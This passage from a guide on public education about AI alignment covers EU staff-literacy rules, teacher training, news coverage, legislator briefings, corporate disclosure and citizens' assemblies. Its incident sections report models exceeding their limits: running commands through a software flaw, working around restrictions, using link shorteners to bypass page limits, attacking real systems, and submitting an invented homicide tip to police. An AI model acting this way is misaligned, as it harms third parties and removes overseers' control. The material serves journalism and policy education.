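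BlueDot has trained about 10,000 people. Even if all of the roughly 1,100 people counted as working full-time on AI safety in 2025 had taken one of its courses, they would make up only about a ninth of that total. Most participants therefore presumably do other work, where some may explain alignment to colleagues or officials. This is a benefit, but the participants volunteered and had a strong interest in AI, so their experience is weak evidence of how well the same course would work for everyone else.

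### Staff training under the EU AI Act

Since 2 February 2025, Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act has required organisations that provide AI systems or use them at work to take measures to give a sufficient level of AI literacy to their staff and to others who operate the systems on their behalf. The Act defines AI literacy as the ability to use AI in an informed way and an awareness of its opportunities, its risks and the harm it can cause. How much is sufficient depends on what these people already know, how the organisation uses the systems and whom the systems affect. The European Commission's guidance does not require employers to test their staff or issue certificates.

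The article does not mention alignment, and in many workplaces other problems matter more. An office that uses a chatbot to draft letters mainly has to worry about errors and personal data. But if a company gives AI agents access to its files or payments, its staff should know that an agent can go beyond its task, as one did in Gray Swan's storage test. They also need to know what the agent has access to, how to stop it and whom to tell. In such a company, an hour on alignment is part of ordinary safety training.

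In November 2025 the Commission proposed weakening the duty in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission and national governments would encourage organisations to promote AI literacy, but the law would no longer require organisations to do so. This was meant to spare companies, especially small ones, a vague obligation. In early 2026 the EU's data protection authorities objected that a duty on governments should add to the employers' duty, not replace it. Parliament and the member states negotiated over the package during the year, so guides written in 2025 may describe stricter rules than those now in force. Employers can check the current text of the article before buying a course that promises "Article 4 compliance".

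The article does little for public debate, whatever its final form, because it covers people who work with AI systems, not customers, pupils or voters. A school that uses AI is responsible for its teachers' competence in using it, but not for their ability to teach about it. The school framework does not fill this gap, since the OECD and European Union state that it is not meant as guidance on enforcing the Act.

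### Preparing teachers

Few teachers have studied how AI models learn. In a 2024 international survey cited by the OECD and European Union, one teacher in three used AI, and three in four reported lacking the knowledge and skills to use it in their teaching. Nearly 40 percent had received some training on AI. In half of the school systems, trained teachers were less likely to report a strong need for more training. This is encouraging, but the survey relied on teachers' own assessments and didn't test their knowledge.

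Training for a lesson on alignment can be short if it concentrates on what the teacher will do in class. In two hours, a group of teachers could answer the true-or-false statements on alignment themselves, play the card game, discuss the likely misunderstandings and practise replies to difficult questions. The most likely question is "Will AI kill us?", and a teacher needs an honest answer that does not take a side. A teacher could say, "Nobody knows. Some experts think it could happen, others think the idea is far-fetched, and we can look at what exactly they disagree about."

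The framework spreads AI literacy across all subjects instead of assigning it to one teacher. This suits alignment quite well. A mathematics teacher can show how a search finds the highest score, a language teacher can compare "the AI wanted to escape" with a plainer description, and a civics teacher can discuss how much risk a society should accept. But each teacher may assume another has explained the basics, so one named person should be responsible for the lesson on how AI systems are trained.

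### Keeping materials up to date

Teaching materials on AI go out of date faster than schools can replace them. Thirteen months passed between the draft and final versions of the European framework. The PISA Governing Board approved the text in April 2026, three months before the attack on Hugging Face and the British results on cheating. A textbook that takes two years to reach classrooms will be even more out of date.

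The solution is to separate material that changes slowly from material that changes quickly. A lesson on how a reward can miss its purpose would have worked in 2016 and will probably still work in 2030. The names of models, their test scores and the latest incidents belong on a separate, dated sheet that somebody revises each term. Statements about what AI cannot do need particular care. The framework's basic knowledge includes the claim that AI lacks critical thinking and originality and only simulates them. Experts disagree about what would count as real critical thinking or originality, and a pupil who has just seen a chatbot solve a hard problem may stop believing the rest of the lesson. A dated statement such as "In tests in autumn 2026, these models could not yet do this" is less impressive than "AI can't do this", but it stays true even if later models succeed.

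### Teaching a disputed subject fairly

Schools have long taught subjects on which adults disagree. German teachers of politics follow the Beutelsbach Consensus, a set of principles from 1976. Under it, teachers may not overwhelm pupils with an opinion, must present as controversial whatever scholars and politicians dispute, and should help pupils work out their own interests. English law requires schools to present opposing views in a balanced way when they deal with political issues.

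Teachers can be balanced and still treat some statements as matters of fact. If one pupil says programmers write a chatbot's answers in advance, the teacher should correct the mistake. If another says AI will probably escape human control within ten years, the teacher should ask for reasons and make sure the class hears the opposing ones. Teachers can use the labels for established points, disputed points and value questions to decide which response is appropriate.

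One of the framework's activities works well for this with a small change. The teacher reads out everyday tasks, and pupils walk to one of four corners to show whether they would leave each task to AI, to people or to both, or are not sure. Anyone may change corners if a classmate convinces them. For alignment, the teacher could instead read out the statement "People will always be able to switch off an AI system that behaves badly." Pupils should write down their answer before they move, or many will follow their friends. Each group then presents the other side's best argument, and the other side decides whether it was accurate. Moving to the "not sure" corner after hearing good arguments on both sides is an acceptable result.

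In another of the framework's activities, pupils prepare arguments for a class debate and then study counterarguments that the teacher has generated with AI. This is harmless for most topics, but it needs more caution when the debate is about how strictly to regulate AI companies, because one of those companies' products then supplies the counterarguments. The product may be fair, but pupils can't easily tell. The teacher can instead use texts by named people on each side, or ask pupils to compare the AI's counterarguments with what critics of the industry have written.

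## Reaching the public through the media and briefing legislators

Most adults will never take a course on AI, so most of what they learn about alignment comes from news reports and videos. Legislators follow the same news and also receive briefings, often from people who want a particular law. In both cases somebody else chooses the facts, usually in a hurry and often from a document an AI company wrote about its own products.

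### What news coverage contains

Until recently, alignment was a minor subject even in articles about the dangers of AI. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analysed English-language articles from six countries, published from January 2022 to October 2024. They used a language model to find the 12,385 articles that described some harm from AI and to sort the harms into seven categories. Among the American articles, 37 percent covered economic, social or environmental harm, 31 percent covered malicious use, and 20 percent covered failures and limits of AI systems. This last group includes misalignment but also problems such as chatbots that do their job badly, so probably well under 20 percent of the American articles covered misalignment.

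American outlets also differed by political leaning. When writing about system failures, left-leaning outlets tended to describe unreliable products and weak safeguards, while right-leaning ones wrote about extinction and loss of control. Allaham and colleagues give examples of this difference but did not quantify it, and only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles came from right-leaning outlets. If the pattern holds more widely, two people who both follow the news on "AI safety" may have read about different problems.

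The study has two other limits. The researchers could retrieve only 17.5 percent of the articles on their list, mainly because the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls, so paywalled newspapers are under-represented. The data end well before the attack on Hugging Face and the panic of September 2026, which probably increased the share of articles on alignment.

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combines a computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024 with 57 interviews with AI professionals to study how people make sense of AI. Three disputes recur in the material: whether AI's abilities come from rules that experts write or emerge from large-scale training, whether an AI system is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to slow development down or speed it up.

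A journalist can take a side in the first two disputes without noticing. "The company programmed its chatbot to refuse" suggests that somebody wrote a rule, and a third of American adults already have this mistaken idea of how AI learns to write. "The chatbot decided to refuse" suggests that the chatbot has a mind. "The company trained its chatbot to refuse such requests, and this time it did" is longer but accurate on both points.

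### Who trains and pays the reporters

Many newsrooms have nobody who can read a technical paper on alignment, and several non-profit organisations try to help by training reporters or paying for their work. The Pulitzer Center, which funds journalism, began its AI Spotlight Series in 2024, with separate courses for reporters new to AI, reporters who want to specialise, and editors. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays early-career reporters to work in established newsrooms for most of a year. It also publishes Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy and AI companies' election spending. Tarbell's donors include Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of the research on AI safety.

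AI companies fund journalism too. The Associated Press has licensed part of its archive to OpenAI since 2023. In 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft promised up to $10 million in cash and software credits for a programme that places AI specialists in American newspapers, including The Philadelphia Inquirer. In 2025 OpenAI paid for Axios to open newsrooms in four more cities.

Editors should disclose beneath an article any funding that might affect it, such as a safety donor paying for the reporter's post or an AI company paying the newspaper, because few readers will look for it themselves. Readers who know about the funding can look more carefully at what the article leaves out. Such funding doesn't prove that the coverage is biased. The Associated Press, which has a licensing deal with OpenAI, has reported prominently on the company's security failures and its disputes with staff.

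### What video reaches and what it costs

Documentaries can reach people who would never read an article on alignment. *The AI Doc* (2026), by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, was released in US cinemas and includes interviews with people who expect catastrophe, people who expect great benefits, and heads of leading companies. However, films date quickly. This one premiered in January 2026, six months before AI agents attacked Hugging Face.

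Online video is cheaper to make and easier to update. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to work out how much attention a dollar buys on YouTube channels about AI safety. GiveWell compares charities by what they achieve per dollar, and the two wanted a similar measure for communication. They used this formula and divided the result by the cost of the videos:

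quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × message

The first three terms give the number of minutes people watched, and the others are weights that the assessor must choose. "Audience" is higher for influential viewers, "fidelity" reflects how well a video explains something important, and "message" runs from −1 to 1 depending on how far the video promotes what the assessor wants people to believe.

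The choice of weights can affect the result more than the data. Robert Miles, one of the first people to make videos on AI safety, had about 31.6 million viewer-minutes at an estimated cost of $1 million, or 32 minutes per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen gave his viewers an audience weight of 12, which raises the figure to about 380. They chose this weight partly because almost everyone they asked named Miles first, and because three people said they worked in AI safety as a result of his videos. This is some evidence of influence, but hardly enough to choose 12 over 4 or 40.

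The costs and viewing figures were uncertain as well:

- The assessors put the cost of one channel, Rational Animations, at about $3.5 million. The channel later told them it was $4.4 million.
- They assumed that viewers watched a third of a typical video. A creator replied that the figure for his most popular podcasts was 12 percent.
- The same creator recalculated the score for his short videos and got 389 instead of 18. Part of the difference came from a dispute about whether to count his unpaid work as a cost.

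Even so, the unweighted figure of 32 minutes per dollar for Miles compares well with advertising. Abramovitch and Chen estimate that a dollar spent on promoting a YouTube video, or on a Super Bowl advertisement, buys about 8 viewer-minutes, not counting production costs. Good explanatory videos therefore look like a cheap way to get attention. In an advertisement for a paid three-month fellowship for twenty video makers, Mox estimated that existing AI safety videos get about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar. That is almost four times the figure for Miles, the best-known creator in the field, so it is a poor basis for an organiser's budget if the video makers are beginners.

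The message weight makes the full formula unsuitable for public education. A donor who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety would score a video that argues for a pause lower, and might score one that presents both sides fairly lower still. Anyone who pays for a video to inform the public should ask for the unweighted viewing time and the full cost, including unpaid work and paid promotion. They should also test whether a sample of viewers understood the video, because viewing time doesn't measure learning.

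### The false murder tip in Philadelphia

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic on 9 October 2026, describes actions its Claude models took on real websites. The models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions to reach data that required payment or a special token, and used link-shortening services to get past a limit on which pages they could open. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. It withheld the names of the organisations involved at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

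The case that made headlines was a false tip about an unsolved murder, submitted through a police website. Since Anthropic had not named the police department, reporters needed the police as well as the company to put the story together:

| Question | Answer | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| What was the model doing? | Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out sample tasks on randomly selected web pages | Anthropic |
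| What had it been told? | Never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Nothing ruled out forms | Anthropic |
| What did it write? | That it might have information and remembered seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page | Anthropic |
| Where and when? | PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July | Philadelphia police |
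| Did it affect an investigation? | No. It was marked as spam and never reached detectives | Philadelphia police |
| When did Anthropic find it? | 28 September | Anthropic, as quoted by the police |
| When did the police learn of it? | 7 October | Philadelphia police |

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives most of these details. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds, from Anthropic's account, that the web page contained no description of the killer. The model had therefore invented the match as well as the witness.

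The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. Nearly all of this delay was in detection, since Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and then nine to inform the police. Landymore (2026) wrote in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that the police had not been informed "for months". This is true, but a reader could easily conclude that Anthropic had known all along and kept quiet. Failing to notice a model's action for ten weeks is a different problem from hiding it, and arguably a more worrying one for anybody concerned about loss of control.

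Headlines gave different impressions of the same event. O'Mara (2026), in *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website*, said in the headline that it had happened in a test and that the tip was flagged as spam. Landymore's headline mentioned neither, and "furious" was a journalist's word for a stern but measured police statement. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) relied on the police because Anthropic had not yet published its account. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, dated 10 October, reported that nobody knew which model was involved or what the tip said, although Anthropic had published both the day before.

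Explaining the model's behaviour is harder than describing it. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports Anthropic's view that most of the actions were "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and this explanation doesn't obviously fit the tip, because no restriction prevented Claude from submitting the form. Claude had instructions to perform a sample task, and on a page for submitting tips it submitted one, with no regard for whether it was true.

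The false tip to the police is a small example of misalignment, since nobody at Anthropic wanted to mislead them. It also shows careless testing, because Anthropic let a model act on live websites with incomplete instructions. Anthis and colleagues list assigning responsibility among the main difficulties people have in making sense of AI, and the wording of a statement can change who seems responsible. "Anthropic's test sent the police a false tip" is safer than "Claude lied to the police" because it names a company that can be held to account.

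To address both problems, the company said it was changing its training, and it switched off live internet access in all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. Rosenberg (2026) reported in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* that Philadelphia police officials had also met Anthropic's representatives.

### Why one report is not enough

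Anthropic's earlier disclosures show how much an account can change. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported on 30 July that, according to the company, a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of model runs and found three incidents. A reader could reasonably have attributed the incidents to a set-up mistake.

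In September Anthropic published a fuller account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company had missed a group of records in July and found a fourth incident among them, from January. Researchers had also edited one record to make it clearer that the model, Claude Mythos 5, was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged that real harm was now more likely and still attacked. The faulty set-up explains how the models reached real computers, but not fully why they attacked them. Anthropic now called the actions misaligned, though it pointed out that the models had kept to the exercises they were given, had sometimes tried to stop, and had not hidden what they did.

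Anthropic then searched 481 million records and reported no other incidents "of similar or worse severity". Within three weeks it had found the false tip. This doesn't contradict the September finding, because Anthropic considers the tip much less severe, but a journalist who had shortened that finding to "no other incidents" would have been wrong.

A reporter can use this checklist for an AI incident:

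1. Read the company's own account and link to it. Do not rely on another outlet's summary.
2. Ask the people or organisations affected. They may know things the company left out, as the Philadelphia police did.
3. Give separate dates for when it happened, when the company found out, and when it told those affected.
4. State what the model had been told to do, what it had been told not to do, and what it had access to.
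5. Describe what the model did before giving anyone's explanation of why, and name the person or company whose explanation it is.
6. Report the actual harm, and keep it apart from harm that could have happened.
7. Ask how many runs there were. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that Mythos 5 exceeded its limits in nine of 43 runs, which is far more informative than "Mythos 5 exceeded its limits".
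8. Say whether the problem looks like misalignment, misuse, ordinary error or bad test design. It may be more than one.
9. Come back to the story when the company, a regulator or an outside evaluator publishes more.

An accurate headline for the Philadelphia case could be "AI company's test sent police a false murder tip, which went to spam". It is less exciting than "Police Furious", but someone who reads only the headline will get the main facts.

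### How legislators learn about AI

Legislators vote on questions that few of them have studied. No one seems to have published a test of their knowledge of alignment comparable to the Searchlight survey of the public. Their speeches are weak evidence of what they know, since advisers or campaigners often help write them. Questions at hearings can mislead too, since a legislator who asks a basic question may already know the answer and want it on the record.

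There is better evidence on what gets legislators' attention. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023) reports an experiment in which Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Some emails told a story and others offered expert information. The stories were about as effective as the expert information at getting legislators to follow links or sign up for an event. The experiment didn't measure what legislators learned or how they voted. Still, someone who wants a meeting has good reason to open with the Philadelphia tip, and should then explain how typical it is.

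Information reaches legislators in several ways, each with its own weakness:

| Source | What it does well | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public hearing | Puts companies' answers on the record | Members have a few minutes each, and the committee's leaders choose most of the witnesses |
| Private briefing | Lets a legislator admit to not understanding something | Nobody outside can check what the legislator was told |
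| Parliamentary research service | Works for all parties and has no law to promote | May have few AI specialists |
| Fellowship | Puts a specialist in the office every day | An outside donor may pay the specialist |
| Expert report | Gives opposing sides a common text | Goes out of date, and few legislators read all of it |

The US Senate's AI Insight Forums show the trade-off between public and private meetings. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, brought senators together with company heads, researchers, trade unionists and others in nine closed sessions. Senators from both parties objected that technology executives were advising Congress out of public view.

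Parliaments can also employ their own experts. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology writes short briefings that outside specialists review before publication. The US Congress closed its equivalent, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995. Other congressional agencies took over some of its work, as did fellows, such as those whom TechCongress and the Horizon Institute for Public Service place in congressional offices. Horizon has received much of its money from Coefficient Giving, and Politico reported critically on this link in 2023. Fellows can be fair-minded regardless of who funds them, but legislators should know where the funding comes from.

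In California, an expert report led to a law. After vetoing the safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics to advise on frontier AI. They published a draft, took public comments and issued a final report in June 2025 that recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, contains versions of all three. SB 53 probably also passed because it required much less of companies than SB 1047 had and because Anthropic supported it.

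### What campaign briefings have achieved

ControlAI's work in Britain is the best-documented case. Official records are better evidence of its success than the group's own figures or an assessment by people who work with the group. The records show a speech on superintelligence that the group helped prepare and a bill it drafted, but also the government's refusal to support the bill.

The briefings have therefore helped put a subject on the parliamentary agenda, but have not changed the law or the government's position. It is also unclear how much of the attention is due to them, because ControlAI's campaign coincided with rapid progress in AI, and some of the legislators who signed its statement might have become concerned anyway.

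A campaign group could test whether its briefings influence legislators by holding them in random order. If it wanted to meet 200 legislators, it could draw lots for the 100 to meet first. After three months, before meeting the rest, it could count how many in each half had asked a parliamentary question about AI. A difference much larger than chance would produce would be good evidence that the meetings had an effect. To learn whether the meetings also left legislators better informed, the group would need to ask both halves a few factual questions.

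### Preparing a briefing

Legislators have to make decisions, so a briefing should be organised around the next one they face. The following steps suit a campaigner, a company or a neutral adviser:

1. Find out what the legislator will have to decide, and when. A general talk on superintelligence is little help to someone who must vote next week on a reporting duty.
2. Write two pages, with the date and the sources. Mark each point as established, disputed or a question of value.
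3. State the strongest opposing case, and ask somebody who holds it to correct the wording. If they refuse, use a text they have published.
4. Set out the choices, including doing nothing, with the main cost of each.
5. Say who pays for the work and which choice the authors prefer.
6. Leave at least half of the meeting for questions, and answer "I don't know" where it is true.
7. Send corrections afterwards if the facts change, even when they weaken the case.

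For example, suppose a legislator has to decide whether companies must report it when a model acts on somebody else's system without permission. The briefing could set out the choices like this:

| Choice | Main argument for | Main argument against | What it would have changed in Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it to the companies | They already publish reports, and may write less freely under a legal duty | A company can stay silent when silence suits it | Nothing |
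| A confidential report to a government office | Officials can compare companies without exposing weaknesses | The public has to trust the office | Officials would have known, but the public might never have heard |
| Notice to those affected within three days of discovery | People can protect themselves | Early information may be wrong | The police would have heard by 1 October, not 7 October |
| A public report within 30 days of discovery | Anyone can check it | Companies might publish a mass of trivial reports | Little, since Anthropic published within two weeks |

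The table shows that no reporting deadline would have shortened the longest delay, the 72 days before Anthropic noticed. Only better monitoring could have done that, so the legislator may want to ask about a duty to monitor as well. Existing law would not have helped much either. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but its definition focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, and would almost certainly not cover a false tip that went to spam.

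### Disclosure and secrecy

Journalists and legislators can only debate what they know about, and most evidence on the behaviour of advanced AI belongs to the companies that build it. Much of what these companies publish is voluntary. In September 2026 the heads of leading companies met President Trump at the White House and signed what he called a "constitution" for policing themselves. According to ABC News, he described it as "morally binding", meaning that nobody can enforce it in court.

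Letting outsiders see the evidence can improve a company's account. Anthropic found the records it had missed in July while preparing to share material with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. On the same day in October, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute published separate analyses of the same nine test runs, so readers could compare the developer's interpretation with the tester's.

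#### Evidence that only the evaluator has seen

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

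That is a serious reason, particularly for anyone who wants AI development to slow down. It is also convenient for Anthropic, since the same information would help its competitors. The conclusion bears directly on whether to pause development, yet readers have to take much of it on trust. They would be worse off without METR, which saw the material, reported that the missing parts mattered, and separately criticised Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration. A redacted report by an outsider who is free to say such things is worth more than a complete report by the company alone.

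#### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees are another source of information, and what happens to them affects what others will say. On 9 October, the day Anthropic disclosed the false tip, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

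The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, because a person can break a confidentiality rule while doing legitimate safety work. To judge between them, an outsider would need to know what the rule said, what information the researchers passed on, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches. A journalist without those facts should report the disagreement without taking a side. Whoever is right, employees who cannot tell which conversations with evaluators are allowed will probably have fewer of them. Companies can reduce this problem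 by writing down in advance what staff may tell evaluators, and legislators can help by protecting people who report dangers to a regulator.

#### A government test nobody can read

Governments also withhold information about AI. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Later that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the release of one of its models at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses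 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

Some of this secrecy may be justified, because developers could train their models to pass a test if they had seen its questions. But the public can debate the rules without seeing the questions. To judge whether the rules are too strict or too weak, people need to know what the government tests for, what counts as failing and who decides.

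Most secrets have a part that can safely be made public:

| What is secret | Good reason for secrecy | What can still be published |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw that nobody has repaired | Criminals could use it | The kind of flaw, with details after the repair |
| Test questions | Developers could train on them | What the test covers, how it is scored and what counts as failure |
| Research methods | Rivals could copy them | An outside reviewer's conclusions and a description of what the company removed |
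| The names of affected organisations | Attackers could target them | What kind of organisation they are, and when the company told them |
| Confidential staff matters | The people involved have a right to privacy | The rule at issue, and how staff may raise concerns |

Whoever wants to keep something secret may also be embarrassed by it, so someone else should check whether the secrecy is justified. METR did this to some extent at Anthropic. Members of both parties on a congressional committee could do the same for the government's tests by reading the framework in confidence and reporting publicly on whether it is strict, whether the government applies it equally to all companies, and how much of it needs to stay secret.

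## Running a citizens' assembly or other public deliberation

A citizens' assembly is meant to find out what people would think about a subject if they had time to consider it, whereas an opinion poll records what they think before they have had much reason to do so. Organisers draw the members by lottery so that they resemble the population, and the members hear evidence, discuss it for several days and make recommendations. A citizens' jury works the same way but is usually smaller. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments and other organisations have run over 1,000 such processes. Only a few have dealt with AI, and the ones described below barely covered alignment. Two older disputes over a new technology give a better idea of how well the public can handle such a subject.

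### Two precedents from biology

In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Biologists disagreed about whether a modified microbe could escape and make people ill. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, as Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board.

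Sullivan chose nine residents from different walks of life for the board, including a nurse, a structural engineer and a former mayor. None did scientific research, though several worked in public health. Sullivan told the council (City of Cambridge, 1976) that a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens would not work because both camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. A board of scientists would not work either, because the issue had arisen from disagreement among scientists, and knowledgeable ones without a fixed view would be hard to find. Sullivan picked the members by hand, but a lottery would have protected better against suspicions of favouritism.

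The board had to consider only whether research at the second-highest of four safety levels might harm public health in the city. It could hire consultants, ask for laboratory plans, and request reports from the safety committees at Harvard and MIT. The Harvard Crimson reported that the board recommended allowing the research under federal guidelines with some extra restrictions. It also quoted two Harvard biologists on opposite sides of the dispute, George Wald and Matthew Meselson, who were both impressed with the board's work. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that the council made the recommendations law in February 1977. According to the National Library of Medicine, the city's rules went beyond the federal ones, for example by requiring the universities' safety committees to include representatives of laboratory technicians. A permanent citizens' committee then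 took over the supervision. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) reported that the committee was taking advice from members of the old board in December 1977.

Britain's "GM Nation?" debate of 2003, on whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops commercially, was far larger and less successful. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) is by its official evaluators. In six weeks, about 20,000 people went to open meetings and the organisers received 36,553 completed questionnaires. Anyone could take part, so people who already cared about the subject were the most likely to do so. The organisers had foreseen this and, as a check on the open meetings, recruited 77 people from a cross-section of the population for ten small groups that met twice. But the open questionnaire became central to the final report.

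*Using Surveys in Public Participation Processes for Risk Decision Making* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues, 2005) compared the questionnaires with answers from a representative sample of 1,363 people. The open responses did not fully represent public opinion. Many people in the sample were ambivalent about GM crops, while others opposed them outright. In *Conduct of the GM public debate* (2003), a House of Commons committee found that the debate had failed to reach beyond a self-selecting group, and that the official reviews of the science and economics came out too late to inform it. The committee blamed the government for providing too little money and setting an "absurdly tight deadline".

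The nine people in Cambridge had more influence than the 20,000 in Britain, partly because their task was easier. The Cambridge council had authority over the laboratories, and the moratorium kept the decision open while the board worked. An assembly on advanced AI will seldom have either advantage, since the companies it wants to influence may be in another country and will go on training models while it meets.

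### Which alignment questions suit an assembly

*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) separates four tasks that people often lump together as "AI governance". Assemblies are well suited to setting out values and acceptable risk, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted properly. They are badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed and specialist knowledge and may involve information that is dangerous to share. An assembly can't meet during an emergency, but it can decide beforehand what officials may do in one. The table applies this division to alignment and adds a fifth task, forecasting.

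| Task | Example | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting acceptable risk | How long should people wait for a useful system while researchers look for ways to control it? | Yes |
| Setting rules for emergencies | Who may order a company to shut down a model, and on what evidence? | Yes, in advance |
| Reviewing conduct | Was it acceptable for Anthropic to take nine days to tell the Philadelphia police about the false murder tip? | Yes |
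| Diagnosing an incident | Why did a group of agents leave its test environment, and are any copies still running? | No |
| Forecasting | How likely is loss of control within ten years? | No |

A citizens' assembly is unsuited to forecasting because a vote adds no evidence. If 30 of 40 members conclude that loss of control over AI is unlikely, their vote shows which witnesses they found convincing but very little about AI.

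Members can't decide how much risk to accept without some idea of how large it is. Organisers could deal with this by asking for conditional recommendations, in which members say which safeguards they would require if the chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100 or 1 in 10. A government could then use their answers whatever it came to believe about the risk, and members who disagreed about the facts could still agree on a rule. If members would require the same safeguards at 1 in 10,000 as at 1 in 10, the dispute between experts over the size of the risk matters less to that decision than it seems to.

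The Cambridge board answered a partly technical question, but it had months to do so and federal guidelines to start from.

### The eight steps

DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* covers the practical work before, during and after an assembly, and follows OECD good practice principles. The table lists the choices that matter most for a subject as disputed as alignment.

| Step | Main choices | Signs of failure |
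|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the question | How broad it is, and whether members may change it | Members spend half their time deciding what to talk about, or only one answer is possible |
| 2. Secure a commitment | Who will answer, how fully and by when | The authority promises only to "welcome" the results |
| 3. Draw the members | How many, which traits to balance, what to pay them | Anyone can sign up, or nearly all the members start with the same view of AI |
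| 4. Prepare the evidence | Who writes it and who checks it | One side first sees the text when the members do |
| 5. Choose the witnesses | Who nominates them, and whether members can call their own | The main witnesses work for the organiser or a funder |
| 6. Deliberate | How many hours, and who leads the small groups | A few people do most of the talking, or staff write the recommendations |
| 7. Vote | What majority a recommendation needs | Nobody publishes the numbers |
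| 8. Publish the response | Who checks that it arrives | One polite letter answers every recommendation at once |

#### The question and the commitment

"What should we do about AI?" is too broad for a few days' work, while "Should parliament pass clause 4?" leaves members little to contribute. A national assembly on alignment could try something in between:

> Under what conditions, if any, should companies be able to release AI systems that act for hours without a person approving each step?

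The words "if any" leave room for a ban, and asking for "conditions" should lead to recommendations that a ministry can use. A question can also concern a single sector. In late 2024, a patients' organisation in Ireland convened a 24-person jury to consider AI in healthcare. The jury asked for strong legislation and regulation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025).

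The commitment should be in writing before the first invitation goes out. It could say, "Within six months the ministry will answer each recommendation separately, and say whether it accepts it and why." The ministry doesn't have to promise to accept the recommendations, since voters did not elect the assembly's members and a government can have good reasons to refuse. But whoever makes the commitment should have power over the subject. For example, a county can decide how its own staff use AI, but it can't make a frontier developer delay a model.

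Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics* reports that a committee of the Irish parliament recommended a national citizens' assembly on AI in its first interim report. The committee repeated the recommendation in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These recommendations show political interest but do not commit the government, so an organiser there would still need the government to promise a reply.

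#### The lottery

A simple lottery can produce an unrepresentative group when the group is small. If 5 percent of a population belongs to a minority, the chance that a random draw of 40 people includes none of them is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent. Organisers therefore usually invite several thousand people at random, ask those willing to take part for their age, education and so on, and draw the members so that the final group matches the population on these traits.

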